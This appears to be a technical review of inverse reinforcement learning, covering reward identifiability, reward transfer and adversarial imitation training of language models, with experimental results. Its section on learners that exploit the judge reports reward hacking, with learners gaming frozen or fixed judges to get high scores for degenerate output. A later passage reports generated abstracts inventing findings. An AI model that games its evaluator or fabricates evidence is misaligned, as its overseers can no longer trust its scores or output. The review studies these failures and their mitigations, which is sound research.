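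The first theorem also has a gap when transitions are random. Its proof requires all the states that might follow $s$ to have the same potential, but matching the expert's policy only requires the average potential to be the same after each action. If an environment picks the next state at random whatever the agent does, every state is linked to every other, but the expert has no reason to prefer any action under any state-only reward, so we can't infer from its behaviour which states it prefers. The result for deterministic environments does not have this problem.

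Their second theorem, a converse of the first, states that only a state-only reward can be disentangled from all dynamics. This is true of rewards that depend only on the state and action. If all actions lead to the same next state, a true reward on states makes them equally good, so the learned reward must not favour one. The theorem as stated also covers rewards that depend on the next state, but it is too strong for these because, by the 1999 result, shaping that uses the actual next state preserves the best policy under all dynamics.

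### Moving the reward to a new maze and a new body

The first of Fu and colleagues' transfer tests used small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The reward was 1 in one state and 0 in the others. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it under new transition probabilities was optimal. With a reward on state-action pairs, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the policy trained on that under the new probabilities was only slightly better than random.

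In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going around a wall, on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. New policies trained on state-action rewards followed the old route, which was now blocked. GAIL's policy, transferred without further training, scored −29.9, and the method that evaluates whole trajectories scored about −41.

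In the third test, a four-legged robot called Ant learned to run, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs.

| Source of the new behaviour | Score on the altered Ant |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Whole trajectories, state-only reward | −43.4 |
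| Whole trajectories, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL, old policy unchanged | −58.8 |

AIRL's reward transferred much better than the alternatives, but a policy trained on it reached only 41% of the score that the same reinforcement learning algorithm reached with the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because AIRL's policy could be retrained in the new body and GAIL's could not. Comparing AIRL with and without the state-only restriction is a fairer test of whether that restriction helps the reward transfer.

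Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the reward doesn't need to transfer. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The true rewards in such tasks usually include a penalty for effort, which depends on the action, so a state-only reward may have been unable to represent what the expert was optimising.

Several later papers reported poor transfer with AIRL. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) called decomposability too restrictive and hard to verify, and proposed a replacement. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. They argue that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, a state-only reward transfers if the rank of $P-I$ is one less than the number of states. They then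 used random matrix theory to show that this condition almost always holds when there are many states and the transition probabilities are random. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, $P-I$ had one singular value of zero and the rest were close to 1, so the condition held.

This condition cannot be sufficient, because it holds in the environment above where actions have no effect. It requires only that the states do not split into separate groups that the agent can never leave, so it often holds. $P$ averages over the expert's actions, but the evidence about the reward lies in the differences between actions. The proof also sets the difference between the learned and true rewards to zero when it solves for the potential, which makes the argument circular.

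Zhang and colleagues concluded that AIRL's framework was not at fault and blamed the reinforcement learning algorithm instead. They learned the reward with PPO, which uses only fresh data, and then trained the policy in the new environment with SAC, which reuses old data. Across three maze transfers and two altered Ants, this combination came close to a policy trained on the true reward. Learning the reward with SAC worked badly. They attribute this to the weights that correct for old data, which can vary widely, but standard SAC does not use such weights. The experimental result is more convincing than either explanation, but the choice of algorithm cannot account for Fu and colleagues' Ant scores, because the same algorithm did much better there with the true reward.

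### Watching the expert in more than one environment

For an expert with an entropy bonus of known weight $\lambda$, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that fits. Choose any function $v$ of the state, and the reward

$$r_v(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

produces the expert's policy, with $v$ as its value function. No other rewards do. Setting $v=0$ gives the reward that basic AIRL learns. In effect, this choice assumes that the expert is short-sighted and picks each action for its own sake.

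Counting gives the same result. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward has 64 numbers. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy fixes only 48 and leaves 16 free, one per state. The three-action example has a single state, so the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

An expert's policy depends on both the immediate reward for an action and the rewards that follow it. Comparing two experts with different discount factors can separate the two. In the example with L and R, an expert with $\gamma=1$ prefers left by odds of $e$ to 1, or about 2.7. With $\gamma=0.5$, the reward at L counts for half as much when the expert chooses, and the odds fall to 1.6. If the expert had instead received a reward of 1 for going left, the odds would be 2.7 in both cases.

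Observing the expert in a second environment can also rule out rewards. If right is changed to lead straight to the end, an expert with the shaped reward from the first table should go left only 2% of the time. An expert with the true reward still goes left 73% of the time, so observing the expert there rules out the shaped reward. It does not rule out a reward of 1 for the act of going left, since left leads to L in both environments. Ruling that out would require a third environment in which left also leads somewhere new.

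Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in a suitable way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward in each environment, with potentials that may differ, can produce the same new reward in both. For example, a potential of 1 at L in both environments moves the reward of 1 from L to the action of going left. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and to two experts who share an environment but discount differently.

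These results assume exact knowledge of the expert's action probabilities. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

A deadline can replace the second environment, because an expert with two steps left behaves differently from one with ten. Cao and colleagues show that the expert's behavior under a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant, under conditions that include the reward being the same at every step and any reward given at the deadline being known. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay put at the start and reach every state within $d$ steps, a deadline of $d+1$ steps is enough.

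In 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extended the single-environment result to continuous states and actions. The expert's behaviour still determines the reward only up to shaping and changes at state-action pairs that the expert's policy never visits. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood doesn't remove this ambiguity, because rewards that differ only by shaping give the demonstrations the same probability.

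Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026), the learner chooses where the expert should demonstrate next. It first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. The paper's bound on the loss in any new environment has two terms. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, so more demonstrations don't reduce it.

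The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and each method had 100 demonstrations. The learner could choose among ten environments, which differed from one another either by about the same amount or by varying amounts. The table shows the loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
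| Active choice after trying each in turn | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When the demonstrations came from only one environment, copying the expert's actions transferred better than learning a reward and optimising it afresh. Inverse reinforcement learning had the advantage here only when the demonstrations came from several environments, although it is supposed to have it whenever the environment changes. GAIL did worst, as one would expect if its reward loses information as the learner improves.

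In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If walls block all the goals but leave open space, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it values all the ordinary squares equally. Both tests used simulated experts that followed the entropy model exactly, with a known entropy weight, which may not be true of real demonstrators.

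### Choosing one reward or keeping them all

If only one environment is available, a convention can still make the answer unique. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) selects, from Cao and colleagues' family of rewards, the one with the smallest average square over the state-action pairs that the expert visits. In the three-action example, this reward is $\log\pi_E$ minus its average under the expert's policy, which gives (0.445, −0.808, −1.501).

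The procedure first clones the expert's policy and then solves a least-squares problem for $v$. If the class of policies is simple enough and contains the expert's, the squared error of the reward falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps. The rate is slower for policies that are merely smooth functions of the state, but there is a proof that no method can do much better.

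These rates measure the distance to the selected reward, which need not be the true one. In the example with L and R, the same criterion assigns 0.134 to going left and 0.134 to being at L, and −0.366 to going right and −0.366 to being at R. It splits the expert's preference evenly between actions and states because that keeps the squares small. The true reward is given only at L. Belomestny and colleagues describe their reward as a representative of the rewards that fit.

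The alternative is to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible set. This shows which conclusions the data support, though it gives no single answer. In the L and R example, once right leads straight to the end, some rewards in the feasible set favour left and others favour right, so the demonstrations alone do not determine what the expert would do there.

If we know that no step has a negative reward, we can predict that the expert will still go left after R is removed, even if we can't tell whether it values L itself or the act of going left. In the original environment, the expert prefers left to going right and then passing through R. Removing R can only make going right less attractive, so every reward that remains in the set favours left.

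According to Belomestny and colleagues' review, other researchers have worked out how much data it takes to estimate feasible sets, both with a simulator and from fixed recordings. Villin and colleagues mention recent work by Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli on selecting rewards that are robust to the remaining ambiguity.

### Fitting the demonstrations and fitting the task

All these methods look for rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a reward can fit the demonstrations and still be bad for the task. They define a task by which policies are acceptable, and call a reward aligned with the task if every acceptable policy has a higher return under it than every unacceptable one.

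Suppose that a courier always delivers parcels along the same street. One reward that fits pays for being on that street, and another pays for the delivery:

| Policy | Return under the street reward | Return under the delivery reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | 10 | 10 |
| Pacing up and down the street | 9 | 0 |
| Delivering by another street | 2 | 10 |

The expert is the best policy under both rewards, so both are consistent with the demonstrations. But the street reward ranks a courier who never delivers anything above one who delivers by a different route. This ranking does no harm if the learner can copy the expert exactly. If roadworks close part of the route, however, a learner trained on the street reward will pace back and forth on the part that is still open instead of delivering by another route.

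Zhou and Li list other reasons the best-fitting reward can be misaligned. There may be too few demonstrations, or they may come from an environment with different dynamics. In either case, an algorithm that relies on a single reward has no protection if that reward is wrong.

Their method, PAGAR, keeps a set of candidate rewards under which the expert does well but need not be the best. It then trains a policy to make its largest regret over the set as small as possible:

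$$\min_\pi\;\max_{r\in R}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(r;\pi')-J(r;\pi)\Big].$$

Computing the inner maximum requires training a second policy to do as well as possible under the current reward. If the courier can no longer take the expert's route, and regret is still measured against a return of 10 under both rewards, pacing has regrets of 1 and 10 and the other street has regrets of 8 and 0. The largest regret is 10 for pacing and 8 for the other street, so the learner takes the other street and delivers the parcel.

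PAGAR's objective is close to the supremum loss, but it compares the learner with the best policy for each reward, while the supremum loss compares the learner with the expert. The two agree in the courier example because the expert is the best policy under both candidate rewards. They differ if some other policy beats the expert under one of them, since PAGAR then sets a target above the expert's return. Doko and colleagues also discard rewards under which the expert does badly, but they still measure the gap from the expert.

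Zhou and Li report that PAGAR outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the environment changed. Their guarantee requires the candidate set to contain a reward that is aligned with the task. If the set is too small, it may contain only misaligned rewards, like the one for the street. If it is too large, no policy does well under every reward in it. The right size depends on which policies are acceptable, which cannot be determined from the demonstrations alone. Zhou and Li recommend starting with a small set and adjusting it according to how well the resulting policies perform, which still requires someone to judge whether a policy completed the task, such as delivering the parcel.

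## Training language models on the gap between reference and generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a decision process. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The expert is a collection of reference answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and the reward player is a model that scores those answers above the learner's. The standard way to train on reference answers, supervised fine-tuning, is behavioural cloning, because it raises the probability of each reference token given the text before it.

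Most of the methods below score only finished answers. The prompt is then the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the return gap is the average score of the reference answers minus the average score of the learner's answers.

### When the environment is text

When a language model generates text, the next state is the current text plus the chosen token, whereas a robot's designer rarely knows exactly what state will follow an action. The model can therefore practice without a simulator, starting from any point in a reference answer. The exact probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because the transitions add no randomness once the prompts are fixed, the min-max loss with an entropy bonus equals the log loss even on a finite sample.

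The text so far also records every earlier choice. So a learner that has the expert's token probabilities at every point in the expert's answers reaches those points as often as the expert does. A clone still gets no practice at dealing with its own mistakes, but text offers few ways to undo one, because the wrong token stays in the text. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where the agent slips 10% of the time. Learning with practice beat learning from demonstrations alone by over 11% in success rate when the agent could climb back after a slip, but the difference was within the margin of error when it could not. A model that reasons before answering can write that an attempt failed and try another, which may be why practice helped more in later experiments on reasoning.

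The learner decides when to stop writing, so survival bias becomes a length bias. When Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a summariser with GAIL's positive reward, it often wrote up to the maximum length and its summaries got worse. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss helped.

### From the gap to a loss

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from the plain supremum loss. For a prompt $x$ with reference answer $y$ and learner's answer $y'$, the scoring function maximises

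$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big].$$

Since this objective is unbounded, their method, SPIN, passes the difference for each pair through a logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-t})$, as the Bradley–Terry loss does. The learner then maximises its score minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from its previous version, $p_t$. The solution is proportional to $p_t\,e^{f/\lambda}$, so $f$ equals $\lambda\log(p/p_t)$ plus a constant that cancels between two answers to the same prompt. The learner can thus serve as its own scoring model, and a single loss trains both players:

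$$\log\Big(1+\exp\Big[-\lambda\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log\frac{p(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\Big]\Big).$$

This is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on human preferences, except that the reference answer is always the preferred one. After each round, the new model replaces $p_t$ and generates new answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that the process has a fixed point where the learner matches the data. Whether the learner reaches that point depends on $\lambda$. If each round finds the exact optimum, the new policy is proportional to $p_t\,(p_E/p_t)^{1/\lambda}$, where $p_E$ is the expert's distribution. In the three-action example, the learner matches the expert after one round with $\lambda=1$ and moves partway, to (0.56, 0.26, 0.18), with $\lambda=2$. With $\lambda=0.5$ it overshoots to (0.88, 0.10, 0.02), and the next round returns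 it to its starting policy, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so it alternates between the two forever. Real training stops short of the exact optimum in each round, which should reduce the overshoot.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same logistic loss but a separate scoring network. In its method, GAD, the expert is a "black-box" teacher, a commercial model that returns text but not its probabilities. The learner trains by GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The division discards the size of the differences, so two answers with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same training signals as two with 0.1 and 0.9. A follow-up, *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), identifies this conversion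 of scores into training signals as the method's main difficulty.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) comes closest to maximising the gap directly. Its learner writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the demonstrations contain only answers. The probability of a reference answer is therefore a sum over every possible chain of reasoning, which is intractable. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ that keeps the learner near a fixed model, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters of the reward $r$ is the gradient of the supremum loss divided by $\beta$. The reward is the probability with which a critic, also a language model, labels an answer as the expert's, so it lies between 0 and 1.

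That version gave the learner very noisy rewards. In the final method, RARO, the critic compares a reference answer with a learner's answer and either picks one as the reference or declares a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the critic receives 1 for picking the reference and 0.55 for a tie, while the learner receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The two rewards total 1.15 for a tie and 1 otherwise, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the derivation no longer applies.

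*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) returns to GAIL's logistic classifier but uses $D$ itself as the reward, as $L_k$ does with $k=1$. For theoretical support it cites *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which multiplies a discriminator's output by the verdict of a verifier, a program that checks answers. *Right in the Right Way* shows that maximising the average of $D$ with the best discriminator minimises the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. As with FAIRL, this equivalence does not hold for a policy step with a fixed discriminator, but the step still goes in the right direction because $D$ rises with the logit. By the rule $-g'(w)$, the step reduces the KL divergence from the expert to the average of expert and learner, which is one of the two terms in the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

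Wulfmeier and colleagues regularise the gap instead. Their version of IQ-Learn minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2\Big],$$

where $v$ is a rescaled state value. The first term is the supervised loss and the second penalises squared rewards, so $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning. Because the next state is certain, one recorded step gives the squared term exactly. In a random environment, noise in $v(s')$ would inflate it. The method needs no text from the learner, and an update on their smallest model took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for supervised fine-tuning and 451 for GAIL, whose learner also has to generate text.

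### Results against supervised fine-tuning

The squared term raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 32.3 to 34.6 on English-to-German translation. Mixing in the learner's own translations made little difference (34.5), as one would expect if mistakes in text are hard to undo. The gains were smaller on summaries and school mathematics, though the outputs were more varied than after ordinary fine-tuning.

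SPIN started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 200,000 chat dialogues. Four rounds on 50,000 prompts from those dialogues raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, and the first round accounted for 2.66 points of the gain. Further supervised training added less than one point. By its second round, SPIN scored higher than DPO trained on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The paper calls its reference data human-annotated, but OpenAI models produced the dialogues, so the experiment tests learning from a stronger model more than learning from people.

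The table shows results for GAD, RARO and RAL (Bou and colleagues' method). GPT-4o assigned GAD's chat scores, and the poetry row gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 rated the learner's poem above the original. The other rows give the percentage of answers that were correct or, for code, passed the tests. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with a verifier's verdict as the reward.

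| Method and task | Supervised fine-tuning | Adversarial method | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD, chat (14 billion parameters) | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| RARO, making 24 from four numbers | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO, mathematics (7 billion) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| RARO, poetry (7 billion) | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |
| RAL, four-digit multiplication | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| RAL, arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
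| RAL, chemical formulas | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

GAD's learner scored higher than its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, which got 51.7. The learner's answers averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher and 319 after supervised fine-tuning, so GPT-4o may have favored longer answers. Human raters also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every pairing.

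The largest differences in the table are weaker evidence about the return gap than they seem, because supervised fine-tuning on bare answers trains a model to answer without reasoning first. Few models can multiply four-digit numbers that way. Fine-tuning on bare answers worked well for converting a molecule's text notation into its chemical formula, where it beat RAL by 13 points. For the other tasks, the verifier column is a fairer comparison because those learners also reason before answering. RARO scored lower than the learners trained with a verifier. RAL matched or beat them, but only after longer training.

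RAL may have an advantage over a verifier on hard problems. If every sampled answer is wrong, a verifier scores them all zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. RAL's judge tended to score near misses higher than other wrong answers, so the learner still received a training signal.

Adversarial training can also follow supervised fine-tuning instead of replacing it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* describes PARED, a discriminator that uses only eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 generated demonstrations for adults and for children. With 4,000 demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning won 79.0% of decided comparisons with the original model, PARED alone won 72.1%, and PARED after fine-tuning won 85.8%. With 500, PARED alone won 64.6% and fine-tuning won 57.9%, which fits the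 theory that a simple reward class needs fewer demonstrations than a large policy class. Maximising the average of the two ratings after fine-tuning lowered the result to 73.8%, so learning the right amount of each feature from the demonstrations helped.

### Learners that exploit the judge

To test what happens if the scoring network stops learning, Chi and colleagues trained it on the fine-tuned learner's answers, froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the learner was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the scoring network kept training, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

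Bou and colleagues saw a similar failure with a fixed judge that had no adversarial training. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick the real abstract from a pair and told it that the real ones were biomedical. The learner's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a judge that trained alongside it, the learner moved to biomedical topics, which its prompt never mentioned, and its abstracts stayed varied.

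Even with continued training, a learner can return to old exploits that the critic no longer detects. RARO therefore draws half of the critic's training pairs from a store of past answers. Without the store, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, until the critic labelled every pair a tie. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of supervised fine-tuning. Removing the critic's reasoning had nearly the same effect. Even the full method oscillated on the poetry task.

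The learner and the scoring network must also start at a similar level. GAD begins with one pass of ordinary training for both networks, and *SODA* (2026), another distillation method, also notes this requirement. Without the scoring network's warm-up, GAD's score with a 7-billion-parameter learner fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below supervised fine-tuning. Larger scoring networks did not help GAD, whereas larger judges consistently helped RAL. This may be because RAL skips the judge's updates when its accuracy is too high, which stops a strong judge from getting far ahead, but the tasks also differed.

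RAL added a store of past answers and averaged the judge's weights over time for its hardest task, writing abstracts of medical grant proposals from their titles. Scientists shown a real and a generated abstract together mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. Abstracts generated later in training cited preliminary findings to support their hypotheses. The learner was given only a title, so it must have invented these findings, and the judge rewards resemblance to real abstracts, which report findings.

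### Reusing the learned score

Wulfmeier and colleagues checked whether the rewards implied by their trained models agreed with standard measures of quality. They found that training partly on the learner's own text was important for consistent results. With this training, the rank correlation was 0.64 with one measure of summary quality, 0.43 with BLEU for translations and 0.17 with correctness in school mathematics. With supervised fine-tuning, all the correlations were close to zero.

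RARO's critic helped choose among finished answers in mathematics. In a knockout tournament between 16 answers to each problem, it raised the 7-billion-parameter learner's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. It did not raise the win rate in poetry. Cai and colleagues also found that the critic could select very different answers at different stages of training, and they could not extract a stable set of criteria from its explanations.

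PARED's reward is easier to inspect, but it was only modestly useful for selection. Its discriminators ranked a demonstration above a model's answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children, but the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat a randomly chosen one in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. Telling the expert from the learner is a different task from ranking the learner's own answers, and the 16 answers were often similar. The learner could search for weaknesses in GAD's frozen network, and picking from a fixed set of answers gives it no chance to do the same with PARED's score.
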